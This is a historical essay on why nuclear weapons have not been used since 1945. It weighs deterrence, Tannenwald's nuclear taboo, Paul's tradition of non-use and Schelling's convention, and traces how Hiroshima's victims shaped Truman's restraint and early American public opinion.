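Every government soon knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima, yet talks on international control of atomic energy were deadlocked by the end of 1946. An arms race followed, and nations accepted few limits on building nuclear weapons for nearly two decades.

No country has attacked with a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki, even in wars that nuclear powers lost. Few people expected this. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, and hardly anyone thought he was exaggerating. Any restraint Hiroshima produced applied to using the bomb long before it applied to building it.

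### The failure of international control

The first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in January 1946, set up an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons. That spring a group of American officials and consultants, including Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The Franck Report had relied on inspectors and bookkeeping. The consultants thought inspectors could never keep up with plants in national hands, but that if an international authority owned the plants, a government that wanted to cheat would have to seize one, which everyone would notice. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, added swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

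Baruch put the plan to the Commission on 14 June 1946. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that nations first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union open its mines and factories while the United States still held the only bombs, whereas the Americans would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan with only a promise to rely on. The Commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

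This outcome fits Franck's diagnosis better than Compton's. Both sides had seen what the bomb did to a city but still could not agree on who should take the first risk. A demonstration would not necessarily have made them agree either. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin's government set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb project, and it would probably have done the same after any explosion that proved the weapon worked.

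Meanwhile, the United States built bombs, slowly at first and then very fast. In the figures below, those through 1960 come from the Department of Energy (1993), and the peak figure comes from NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads.

| Year | Warheads in the American stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1955 | 2,422 |
| 1960 | 18,638 |
| 1967 (peak) | 31,255 |

The explosive power of the stockpile grew faster still, from 0.04 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) in 1945 to more than 20,000 in 1960. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and was about 12,187, held by nine countries, at the start of 2026. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, after the Cold War, and the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling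 warheads they retired earlier. The number available to armed forces is rising again, and SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, expects the total to start rising too.

Some restraint on building nuclear weapons did come later. A treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 most countries gave up the right to acquire the bomb, including Sweden and Switzerland, which had once assumed they would have it. American and Soviet negotiators then began to limit missiles, and from the 1980s to reduce them. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, dates the opening for these agreements to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A crisis in which no nuclear weapon was used thus did more to get the two governments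 to negotiate than the destruction of two cities had, though everyone involved knew what had happened to those cities.

### Fear of retaliation

The most common explanation of why no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 is deterrence. A government holds back from attacking a nuclear-armed rival because it must expect a nuclear attack in return, and the damage would outweigh anything it could gain. By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union could each do the other unbearable harm, and deterrence explains well why neither attacked the other after that.

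Deterrence requires leaders to believe that the weapon is devastating and that the other side would really use it. They could have learned the first from an explosion on a barren island, and the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s demonstrated it again on a far larger scale. Hiroshima may have done more for the second, since it showed that an American president would order a nuclear attack. Threats from a country that had demonstrated the bomb and then publicly renounced it would have been harder to believe. Yet Britain, France and China have never used a nuclear weapon in war, and other governments still take their ability to retaliate seriously, so deterrence could have worked without the bombing of Hiroshima.

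But deterrence leaves many cases unexplained, as the political scientist Nina Tannenwald points out in *The Nuclear Taboo*. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb until 1949 and an overwhelming lead for years afterward, yet it did not use the bomb in Korea. In Vietnam it dropped conventional bombs equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, but no nuclear weapons, on an enemy that had none. In 1991 it could have destroyed Iraqi troops in the desert with a small nuclear weapon without killing many civilians. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Countries without the bomb have also attacked countries that had it, as China did in Korea and Argentina did in the Falklands, apparently without much fear of a nuclear reply.

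Deterrence can explain some of these cases. China and North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed ally, the Soviet Union, that might have struck back for them. But Argentina had no such ally, and neither did Iraq in 1991.

The political scientist John Mueller goes further and argues that nuclear weapons were irrelevant. In his view, the industrial countries had come to find major war repugnant and would have avoided another one anyway. If so, the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki contributed little to that repugnance compared with the tens of millions of deaths in the two world wars. Tannenwald replies that many smaller wars still took place, and that a nuclear power could have used the bomb most safely in those.

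### Scarce bombs, poor targets and luck

The United States had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners wanted them for a possible war with the Soviet Union. This largely explains non-use in the late 1940s. It explains much less by the end of 1950, when the Americans had 299 bombs and Chinese armies were driving them back through Korea.

Commanders there also had trouble finding good targets, because enemy troops were scattered across mountains and often moved at night. In 1967 four scientists who advised the Pentagon, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, concluded that tactical nuclear weapons (small ones for use on the battlefield) would give the United States no decisive advantage in Vietnam.

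Neither explanation relies on Hiroshima. But whether targets are scarce depends on what a government counts as one. The planners of 1945 had chosen a city, and in 1950 American bombers could reach Chinese cities. Targets were scarce only because American leaders did not want to do to China what they had done to Japan. One reason, and perhaps the main one, was fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union.

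Luck also played a large part. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) describes two occasions when events removed the temptation to use the bomb. In the summer of 1950, the North Koreans had trapped American and South Korean forces around the port of Pusan, and people in Washington and London openly discussed using it. Then the landing at Inchon turned the war around. In the crises of the 1950s over Quemoy, an island that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast, the Americans conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan. China did not invade, but Schelling thinks Eisenhower might have authorized the artillery's use against an invasion force at sea or on a beach with no civilians, and that his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, may have seen a superb chance to make the weapon respectable.

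If it had, the record of non-use might have ended within about a decade of Hiroshima, when the survivors were still young and the photographs still recent. This counts against any theory in which the memory of the victims was enough to prevent another attack. We should also be cautious about every other theory, because we have only one history to observe and luck may explain part of it.

### How a taboo formed against American resistance

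Tannenwald's own explanation, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), is that people came to regard the use of nuclear weapons as wrong. She defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using them first. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong, which helps to produce non-use. Like other taboos, it concerns something dangerous and draws a bright line, beyond which people expect terrible and unpredictable consequences. It is weaker than most taboos because no law that the nuclear powers accept forbids every use, and governments may own the weapons and plan to fire them.

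She finds no such belief in 1945. In a poll shortly after the war, about 86 percent of Americans approved of the bombings, and only pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists protested. Air force planners concluded that October that they had gained "an additional weapon" and could keep their strategy of bombing cities. For about five years most Americans worried little about the bomb, and experts did not think it could decide a war by itself.

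People could also have classed the bomb with poison gas, as Franck's committee had hoped. That possibility worried American officials when reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, and was one reason they played down the evidence. In June 1946 *The New Yorker* reported that the Army wanted to prove the new bombs deserved the same respect as rockets, mines and ordinary shells. The victims clearly mattered here, because an explosion over an empty island would have produced no patients, and the comparison with gas would have depended on later evidence, such as the fallout from tests in the 1950s.

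Two early decisions helped set the bomb apart from conventional weapons. The bombings had shaken Truman more than he admitted in public, and he refused to give the military custody of atomic weapons, putting a civilian agency in charge instead. In August 1948 a United Nations commission defined a new category, weapons of mass destruction, that grouped atomic bombs with chemical and biological weapons. Hiroshima was not the only source of that category. Vannevar Bush, who drafted the phrase behind it in 1945, later wrote that he had mainly been thinking of biological weapons.

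The Eisenhower administration then tried to undo the distinction. When it took office in January 1953, small battlefield nuclear weapons were becoming plentiful, and it wanted to rely on them because they cost less than large armies. In February Dulles told the National Security Council that the government should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In October he said that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Later that month Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions, and in December 1954 NATO adopted plans to use them first against a Soviet invasion.

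Dulles also made the case in public, comparing atomic weapons with the Allied bombing of German cities and writing in 1957 that new designs could confine the damage largely to chosen targets. Eisenhower told reporters in March 1955 that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". The government watched peace groups, held back information about radiation and put out some claims it knew to be false.

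The campaign failed. In May 1957 Dulles admitted that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make America look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". Franck and his colleagues had made almost the same comparison in the sentence the censors removed. By August 1958 Eisenhower was telling his advisers that the new hydrogen weapons were not "as powerful as is world opinion today". Neither man had come to share the taboo, but both had concluded that they could not ignore it.

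Tannenwald describes four pathways by which the belief spread, and the dead of Hiroshima do not matter equally in all of them.

In the pathway she calls societal pressure, citizens and international organizations make a weapon a political liability. In October 1949, the people of Hiroshima defied the occupation authorities and held the first rally openly demanding abolition of the bomb. The mass movement began only after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The bombed cities gave it witnesses and a symbol, but fear of fallout drew its largest crowds, and the protesters were mostly worried about their own children.

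In normative power politics, a government tries to discredit a weapon that gives its rival an advantage. The Soviet Union had the larger army, so throughout the 1940s and 1950s it proposed banning the bomb while building its own. Tannenwald reports that 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition of 1950, which a communist-led peace council organized. Moscow would have had this motive even if the bomb had killed no one. Hiroshima made the Soviet case easier to argue, because Moscow could accuse the United States of an attack it had actually carried out.

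Individual leaders could also refuse to use the weapon out of conscience or because they thought it useless. Truman is the strongest example of a leader affected by the victims of 1945. In the 1960s Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretaries of defense and state, privately ruled out striking first, and Rusk later wrote that Americans who did so would have worn "the mark of Cain". He was talking about the people a future attack would kill, and the thought of such an attack might have been enough to restrain him even without an earlier one.

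The last pathway is repetition. Each time a government gets through a crisis without using the bomb, non-use becomes more of a custom, and people eventually feel bound by it. This can start from scarcity, fear or luck and does not depend on anyone's death.

Tannenwald adds that chance mattered. If Eisenhower had been president before Truman, she writes, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

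*From Hiroshima to Ukraine*, an essay in E-International Relations (2025), takes the more familiar view that the two bombings "inaugurated a lasting nuclear taboo". Tannenwald's chronology is hard to reconcile with this view if it means that the bombings were enough on their own to create the taboo. Dulles set out to have nuclear weapons treated as ordinary weapons eight years after the bombings, and most of the pressure that defeated him built up after 1954. But the taboo's slow start does not prove that it could have formed without the deaths. Woolf thinks the norms formed when atmospheric tests "combined with memories of Hiroshima", and if both were needed, the tests alone would have achieved less.

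The horror that people now feel about Hiroshima is also partly a result of the nuclear taboo. American approval of the bombings fell from 86 percent in 1945 to slightly more than half in 1994, and Tannenwald suggests that people judged Hiroshima more harshly because they had come to reject nuclear weapons in general. Therefore, not all of that horror can count as a cause of the taboo.

### Reputation and convention

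T. V. Paul, another political scientist, thinks Tannenwald overstates the case. In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul (2010) objects that a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear powers have published strategies for using their weapons and have considered using them in many crises. He calls the restraint a tradition of non-use instead. In his account, governments first realized how horrendous a nuclear attack would be, then saw that launching one would damage their reputations, and so deterred themselves. Repeated restraint became a tradition, which partly explains why nuclear powers have not attacked countries without the bomb with nuclear weapons. Governments could abandon the tradition if their circumstances changed enough.

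Dulles's remark about Germany fits Paul's account very well, since Dulles was worried about America's reputation and did not think the weapon wrong. The account starts from knowledge of the bomb's effects, which Paul calls a material fact. Physicists could have worked out most of those effects from tests. But reputation depends on what the public abroad can imagine, and people who had seen pictures of Hiroshima could understand what a second attack would mean without an expert's help. The deaths probably increased the damage that using the bomb again would do to a government's reputation. Even without them, a later attack could have damaged that reputation, because it would have created victims for the world to see.

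The two theories differ most over what would happen if somebody broke the rule. A tradition that rests on precedent could collapse after one use, as each government felt free to follow. A taboo might survive or even grow stronger, just as people still condemn incest when they learn of a case. Tannenwald concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than that, because there are few states and the whole world would see the violation. Nobody has broken the rule, so this difference is untested. The better evidence for her view is that officials themselves spoke of a taboo from the early 1950s, and that Dulles regarded objections such as those of the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, as moral.

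Schelling's explanation requires less agreement about morality. He calls non-use a convention, meaning a rule that holds because everyone expects everyone else to keep it. Nuclear weapons are special largely because people perceive them as special. By the end of the 1950s engineers could make a nuclear weapon smaller than the largest conventional bomb, but the convention still ruled out using it. Schelling's practical reason is that both sides in a war can recognize "no nuclear weapons" as a rule without talking to each other, while "only small nuclear weapons" gives them no obvious place to stop.

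He finds similar lines elsewhere in war. American aircraft did not bomb air bases in China during the Korean War, and Chinese aircraft touched down in North Korea on their way to attack, as if to respect the rule. That line formed without a massacre because it was easy to see. By the same reasoning, a convention against nuclear use could have formed without Hiroshima if governments had some other way to learn that the bomb was different, such as Franck's demonstration.

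The convention then grew stronger over time. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said that for "19 peril-filled years" no nation had used nuclear weapons against another, and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling reads this as protecting an investment that grew more valuable each year. Both superpowers also spent heavily on conventional forces in Europe. That spending made sense only if they thought a war there might stay non-nuclear, although the Soviet Union officially denied that it could.

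Still, the deaths at Hiroshima may matter more for sustaining the convention than they did for starting it. Schelling called his lecture "the legacy of Hiroshima", and he quotes the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who in 1985 saw the city turning into something like a religious site and called this "one of the most hopeful developments of the nuclear era". Ceremonies and pilgrimages help pass the convention on to people who never lived through a nuclear crisis, and it is hard to imagine anyone making a pilgrimage to an island cratered by a demonstration.

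### Signs of erosion

Recent writers disagree about how strong the inhibition is, and many think it is weakening. Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, argues that the norm is weaker than a taboo, mostly on the basis of survey experiments. Hoekema (2026), in *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo*, reports a growing feeling that nuclear weapons are "normal" weapons. Hoekema sits on the council of Pugwash, a group of scientists that has campaigned on nuclear dangers since 1957. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, says the taboo is fast diminishing and blames explicit nuclear threats by world leaders. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026.

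These are mostly judgments about what leaders say. Leaders' words are evidence about a taboo, since a taboo is a belief, but they are weaker evidence about whether leaders will use nuclear weapons. Russia has repeatedly made nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and has not carried them out. Moral revulsion could fade considerably while deterrence and concern for reputation still prevented an attack.

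American planning offers more concrete evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon is preparing guidance that gives a larger role to tactical weapons and limited strikes. Elbridge Colby, who is in charge of defense policy, said in August that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises that did not threaten America's survival. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads the nuclear forces, said the aim was to make adversaries less willing to use such weapons. The review may also reduce the demands on long-range forces, which could help avoid an arms race. In 2005 Tannenwald had listed developments that could undo the taboo, including new roles for nuclear weapons and smaller warheads that blur the line with conventional ones.

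Some scholars now doubt that a norm of this kind simply holds or breaks. The political scientist Stacie Goddard told IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, that the simplest view is that people absorb and obey a single rule against use. More recently, researchers have studied how people argue over what a norm means. A government might defend a nuclear strike in moral terms, for instance by promising that an accurate, low-yield warhead would spare civilians, an argument Dulles tried unsuccessfully in 1957.

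How well it would do today depends on what people object to. If they object to the killing of civilians on the scale of Hiroshima, a small warhead aimed at a remote bunker may seem acceptable. The controversies of the 1970s suggest the objection was broader. Protests led President Carter to shelve the neutron bomb, a small weapon with reduced blast that kills mainly by radiation, because critics feared it would make nuclear war easier to start. The United States also gave up the idea of digging canals and harbors with nuclear explosions, partly because officials did not want the world to get used to them. Schelling recalls that arms controllers even dismissed a plan to generate electricity by setting off tiny hydrogen bombs underground. They felt no need to explain why, though the explosions would have killed nobody.

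## What the dead taught Truman that the test had not

The deaths at Hiroshima could have led to restraint most directly through President Harry Truman, who had the power to order or forbid the next attack. In July 1945 he received a detailed report of the test explosion in New Mexico, which killed nobody. In August he received reports of the Hiroshima bombing, which, as Burr notes, killed at least 70,000 people at once and many more later. Comparing what Truman wrote and ordered after each report is about as close as history comes to an experiment on whether restraint required deaths, although it has only one subject.

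### What he took from the test

Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after he became president. Stimson gave him a three-page memorandum in which he called it "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history" and warned that it might one day destroy modern civilization. Groves brought a 23-page report on the project, including the plans for using the weapon. The meeting lasted 45 minutes at most, and Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much in that time. Still, Truman had heard before the first test that the bomb was no ordinary weapon.

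Groves's report on the New Mexico test reached Stimson on 21 July at Potsdam, where Truman was meeting Churchill and Stalin. Groves estimated the energy of the explosion as equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT or more. Stimson noted that the report gave Truman "an entirely new feeling of confidence". Churchill thought Truman was "a changed man" who now stood up to the Russians.

In his Potsdam journal, Truman (1945) described the weapon on 25 July as "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world" and wondered whether it was the destruction by fire foretold in ancient prophecy. He noted that the test had disintegrated a 60-foot steel tower, left a crater 1,200 feet across and knocked men down almost six miles away. He then wrote that the bomb could "be made the most useful" and that the United States would use it on Japan by 10 August.

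The test had impressed Truman and even frightened him a little, but it had not made him want to hold back. His advisers also still did not understand some of what the bomb would do to people. On 30 July Groves told General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, that troops could move into the area of an explosion within half an hour. The historian Barton Bernstein takes this as a sign of how poorly officials understood the dangers, although Oppenheimer had told Groves's deputy in May that precautions against radiation were needed.

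### A city that he took for a base

A passage in the same journal entry started Wellerstein on the argument of his 2025 book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Truman wrote that he had told Stimson to use the bomb so that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". He added that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the United States could not drop the bomb on "the old Capitol or the new" (Kyoto or Tokyo).

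Every place on the final target list was a city full of civilians. Wellerstein argues that Truman did not know this. Groves wanted to bomb Kyoto. Stimson was determined to save it, and he contrasted it with Hiroshima, which had a large army base. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein thinks that Stimson exaggerated the contrast and that Truman believed he was choosing a military target over a city. Sparing Kyoto was Truman's one real decision about the bomb before the attacks, and on this account he misunderstood it.

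Truman had little to do with the rest. General Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, issued the order to attack on 25 July. Malloy (2023) calls it the closest thing to a presidential directive on using the bomb, but it was Stimson who personally approved it. In an interview with Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, Wellerstein said he had seen no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw the order. Under it, the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman may not have realized how soon that would be, because the schedule Stimson showed him on 24 July listed only plutonium bombs, not the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

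The best evidence for a misunderstanding is how Truman's language changed within a few weeks. *A “purely military” target?* (Wellerstein, 2018) compares five drafts of Truman's 9 August radio address with the version he delivered. The table shows the drafts and the final version alongside his other statements.

| Date in 1945 | Text | What it says about the target or the victims |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Journal | The target will be "a purely military one" |
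| After 6 August | Second draft of the address | Hiroshima is "purely a military base", chosen to spare women and children |
| 8 or 9 August | Fifth draft | Hiroshima is still "purely" military, but the bomb now needs a justification: it will shorten the war and save American lives |
| 9 August | Address as delivered | Hiroshima is "a military base", chosen to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible" |
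| 10 August | Remarks to the cabinet | Killing another 100,000 people would be "too horrible" |
| December | Notes for a speech | The bomb is a force for "the wholesale slaughter of human beings" |

Truman called the attack "the greatest thing in history" when he heard of it on 6 August. On the morning of 8 August, Stimson showed him an aerial photograph of the ruined city. Newspapers that day and the next reported that the bomb had destroyed 60 percent of Hiroshima, and one guessed that 200,000 people had died, which was too high. Fewer than a tenth of the casualties were military. Truman spoke to Stimson of the "terrible responsibility" he now bore. Wellerstein believes that Truman understood only then what he had let happen. The attack on Nagasaki was already under way, and in Wellerstein's view it took Truman by surprise.

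Wellerstein says that this reading is not conclusive. The phrase "purely military" appears in both the journal and the drafts, which suggests that Truman believed it. But Wellerstein allows that the speechwriters may have copied the phrase from the journal, in which case the drafts are not independent evidence. The timing is also a little awkward, because the fifth draft borrows from a letter dated 8 August, the day of the photograph, yet still calls Hiroshima purely military. Truman then told the country that Hiroshima was a military base when he must have known better, so he was willing to use the claim as public relations.

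The private journal is stronger evidence than the speech. Wellerstein also points out that officials had given Truman a sample announcement that named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. But Stimson had told Truman in June that he worried the air force would leave no undamaged place to show the weapon's strength. If Truman remembered that conversation, it is hard to see how he could have pictured an isolated base.

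Other historians had noticed the journal entry long before. Burr writes that Bernstein and Richard Frank were among those who argued that Truman either did not understand the power of the new weapon or had deceived himself about the targets. Self-deception is a serious alternative to Wellerstein's explanation because it fits the same documents. Truman might have written the same entry if he had not wanted to know that he was about to kill children.

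Reviewers have mostly been persuaded. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder, a retired intelligence official and arms control negotiator, finds Wellerstein's case on the targets strong. He or she connects it to the political scientist Warner Schilling's older thesis that Truman and most other presidents made the smallest decisions they could in order to keep their options open. The Truman Library Institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026) praises a "bold and arresting interpretation". *Publishers Weekly*, in a line that Wellerstein quotes on the book's website, called the book "a remarkable act of reading between the lines", though relying on such inference is also a risk.

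Truman's later statements suggest otherwise. In his memoirs, quoted in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, he wrote that he "regarded the bomb as a military weapon". Kuznick notes that Truman always denied feeling remorse and bragged of never losing sleep over the decision. Snowman (2023), in *Truman and the A-bomb*, recalls that Truman told an interviewer in the 1960s that it was just a big bomb and not his biggest decision. He was defending his record years afterward, so what he wrote and said in private in 1945 deserves more weight. But the later remarks are a reason not to portray him as more consistent than he was.

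### The order to stop

On 10 August Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that the president did not like the idea of killing "all those kids". Groves wrote a memorandum about the next bomb that same day, and Marshall added a note that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". Until then the military had needed no further permission. The rule that only the president can order an American nuclear attack goes back to this note.

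Truman may also have given the order to protect negotiations with Japan, whose first offer to surrender had arrived that day and was before the cabinet. An atomic attack might have wrecked the talks, and the United States gave up very little by pausing, since no bomb would be ready for about a week. Wallace is our only source for the reason Truman gave, but he had no obvious reason to invent it, and Truman used much the same language for years.

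Despite what he felt, Truman did not rule out using the bomb again. On 9 August he wrote to Senator Richard Russell that he regretted "the necessity of wiping out whole populations" and would not do it until it was absolutely necessary. On 14 August, with no final answer from Tokyo, he met the British diplomat John Balfour. Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes Balfour's report that Truman "sadly" saw no alternative but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo, one of the two cities he had ruled out in his journal three weeks earlier. Japan surrendered within hours. According to National Geographic (2020), a third attack would have been very likely if the war had lasted a few more days.

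The deaths had made Truman sad about using the bomb and had made him insist on deciding for himself whether to use it, but they had not yet made him unwilling to do so. In notes for a speech to journalists that December, he wrote that a quarter of a million young Americans had been worth "a couple of Japanese cities". He still thought so, he wrote, but could not help thinking of the women and children. Unredacted points out that Marshall's estimate in June had been about 31,000 casualties.

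### Custody, Berlin and Korea

Truman grew more reluctant to use the bomb over the next few years, which mattered because he had reserved that decision for himself. The main dispute was over his choice to leave the bombs in the custody of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. On 21 July 1948, a few weeks after the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, the military chiefs came to the White House to ask for custody. The National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948) records their main argument, that whoever had to deliver the bomb should also control it.

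Truman cut them off. He told them to understand that "this isn't a military weapon", in the version Wellerstein quotes in full in *What You May Not Know About Truman*. He said it was for wiping out "women and children and unarmed people", and they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, answered that 98 percent of the money for atomic energy was going into weapons, and that the spending made no sense if the country was not going to use them. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, recorded the exchange in his journal, part of which the National Security Archive has published. Three days later Truman announced that custody would stay with civilians. In his public statement (Truman Library, 1948), he defended the decision by citing the program's progress under civilian control.

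His officials did not share his view. That September, a draft National Security Council paper advised against any official debate on whether to use the bomb, because the Soviets should be given no reason to think the United States would hold back. Allen (1948) agreed in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, and added that the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb if it would shorten a war and save American lives. Truman never settled the policy. In an extract from the book published on CrimeReads, Wellerstein suggests that Truman may have avoided the subject because he did not want to think about using the weapon at all.

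Truman faced a harder test in the Korean War. In November 1950, with Chinese troops in the war, he told reporters that a president always had to consider using the bomb. He added that he did not want to see it used, calling it a terrible weapon that should not be used on "innocent men, women, and children". He never authorized its use. In 1951 he transferred a small number of bombs to the military but kept the sole authority to order an attack. Ross explains that, in Wellerstein's account, the transfer was part of an unspoken bargain, because Truman was about to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, and needed to show that he supported the armed forces.

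Truman's aversion to using the bomb does not fully explain his restraint in Korea, where targets were scarce and American leaders feared a wider war. Nor did it stop him from building weapons. He supported more tests, approved the hydrogen bomb and presided over the first great expansion of the stockpile, partly because he feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead. In his last weeks in office he warned Congress that atomic war was "not a possible policy for rational men", since it could destroy civilization. Stimson had warned him of that danger in April 1945, before any bomb had exploded.

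Wellerstein gives a weaker and a stronger version of his largest claim. In his summary of the book, he calls Truman's horror "a major factor" in why Nagasaki was the last atomic attack. On his page about the book, he writes that Truman's decision and his misunderstanding of it became "the major reason" nuclear weapons have not been used since. The weaker version is plausible for the years up to 1953. The stronger one would need evidence that Truman's views bound his successors, and Ross notes that the book does not trace this influence into later administrations. Eisenhower, the next president, set out to treat nuclear weapons like any others. Sole presidential authority also does not restrain a president who wants to use the bomb.

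### Whether a demonstration could have taught him the same

Truman held two of the beliefs behind his later aversion to using the bomb before it had killed anyone. In July 1945 he thought that the bomb was uniquely terrible and that dropping it on women and children would be wrong. He ruled out Kyoto and Tokyo as targets, though Stimson had also given him a strategic reason to spare Kyoto.

If Wellerstein is right about the misunderstanding, the thought of victims was enough to make Truman spare a city, and he lacked only a fact about Hiroshima that Stimson could have told him in one sentence. He happened to learn it through the deaths. If Truman had instead deceived himself, he could have learned the fact earlier but avoided it until the photograph and the casualty reports made that impossible. In that case, no briefing would have had the same effect as the deaths. The documents do not settle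 which is true, so they cannot fully settle whether Truman's restraint required the bombing of Hiroshima.

A demonstration would probably not have moved Truman much as a spectacle. It would have been a second New Mexico test with foreign observers, and the first had left him confident and eager to use the weapon. But somebody would first have had to persuade him to hold one by explaining why the United States should not simply bomb a place on the target list, and the obvious reason was that families lived there. Truman would also have had to take the operation away from Groves and choose the time and terms himself. He would then have come out of the war with the same scruple about civilians and the same personal control over the bomb that Wellerstein traces to the days after Hiroshima, but almost entirely because of the argument beforehand rather than the explosion.

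No such argument took place in front of Truman. Wellerstein finds that his government held no real debate over whether to drop the bomb, and that Truman's main action was to leave existing plans alone. The National Park Service's *Harry Truman’s Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* gives the more familiar account, in which the president had four options, one of them a demonstration on an unpopulated island.

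Truman would have found it harder to conclude, as he had by 1948, that the bomb was not a military weapon if it had not killed so many civilians. In July 1945 he believed it could be used against soldiers and sailors, and an explosion on an empty island would have given him no reason to change his mind. Strictly speaking, he drew too broad a lesson from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombs killed mostly civilians there because the planners had aimed them at cities. On 13 August 1945 General John Hull, a war planner, and Colonel L. E. Seeman, one of Groves's associates, were already discussing how to use the next bombs to support landings on Japanese beaches. A president who had seen only a demonstration might have regarded Chinese troops in Korea in 1950 as a purely military target for the bomb.

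A demonstration would have killed no one, so Truman would also have had nothing to atone for. Lauder quotes Wellerstein's conclusion that Truman took personal control of the weapons "in something like atonement" for having used them. Guilt over real deaths may well hold up better under pressure from generals than a scruple about hypothetical ones.

Deaths alone did not lead Truman to restrict a weapon, however. The National Park Service estimates that air raids killed 333,000 people in Japan between April 1944 and August 1945, most of them with ordinary bombs. Truman later said that these raids had done far more damage than the atomic bomb. Yet he never decided that incendiary bombs were not military weapons, or that only a president could authorize their use. Stimson's memorandum and the report of the test had already led him to see the atomic bomb as different from other weapons, which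 is why the deaths at Hiroshima affected him as they did.

Other officials read the same reports from Japan and drew no such lesson. Groves worked to have the next bomb ready as soon as possible. On 28 August he and a doctor at the Oak Ridge hospital dismissed the news of radiation sickness as propaganda and attributed the injuries to "good thermal burns". Royall knew by 1948 what had happened in both cities and still thought it senseless to build bombs and not use them. Groves, at least, had less to discover than Truman, since he had helped pick the cities and accepted the deaths in advance. Truman was shocked because he had expected something else. If he changed because he was surprised, the same reports might have had little effect on a president who had read the target list carefully and approved it.

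## What knowledge of the victims did to public opinion

Truman learned within days what had happened to the people of Hiroshima. Most Americans heard just as quickly that one bomb had destroyed a city, but for a year they heard little about what it had done to the people there. That delay makes it easier to judge whether public horror at the victims' suffering led to the later restraint, because Americans knew that many people had died before they learned in detail how.

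### Approval in 1945

About two weeks after the bombings, and shortly after the Japanese emperor announced the surrender, Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10 percent disapproved. The surrender explains this approval better than ignorance of the scale does, since one newspaper had even overestimated the death toll. In September, George Gallup wrote that the public believed the bomb had hastened the end of the war, even though such weapons threatened the security of mankind.

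A Roper poll that *Fortune* magazine published in November offered more choices. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Sagan and Sinclair, 2024) reports that fewer than 5 percent of respondents said the United States should not have used the bomb. Another 14 percent would have dropped the first one on an unpopulated place as a warning and attacked cities only if Japan still refused to surrender. Even after the destruction of two cities, a larger share, almost 23 percent, thought the United States should have quickly used many more bombs before Japan had a chance to give up.

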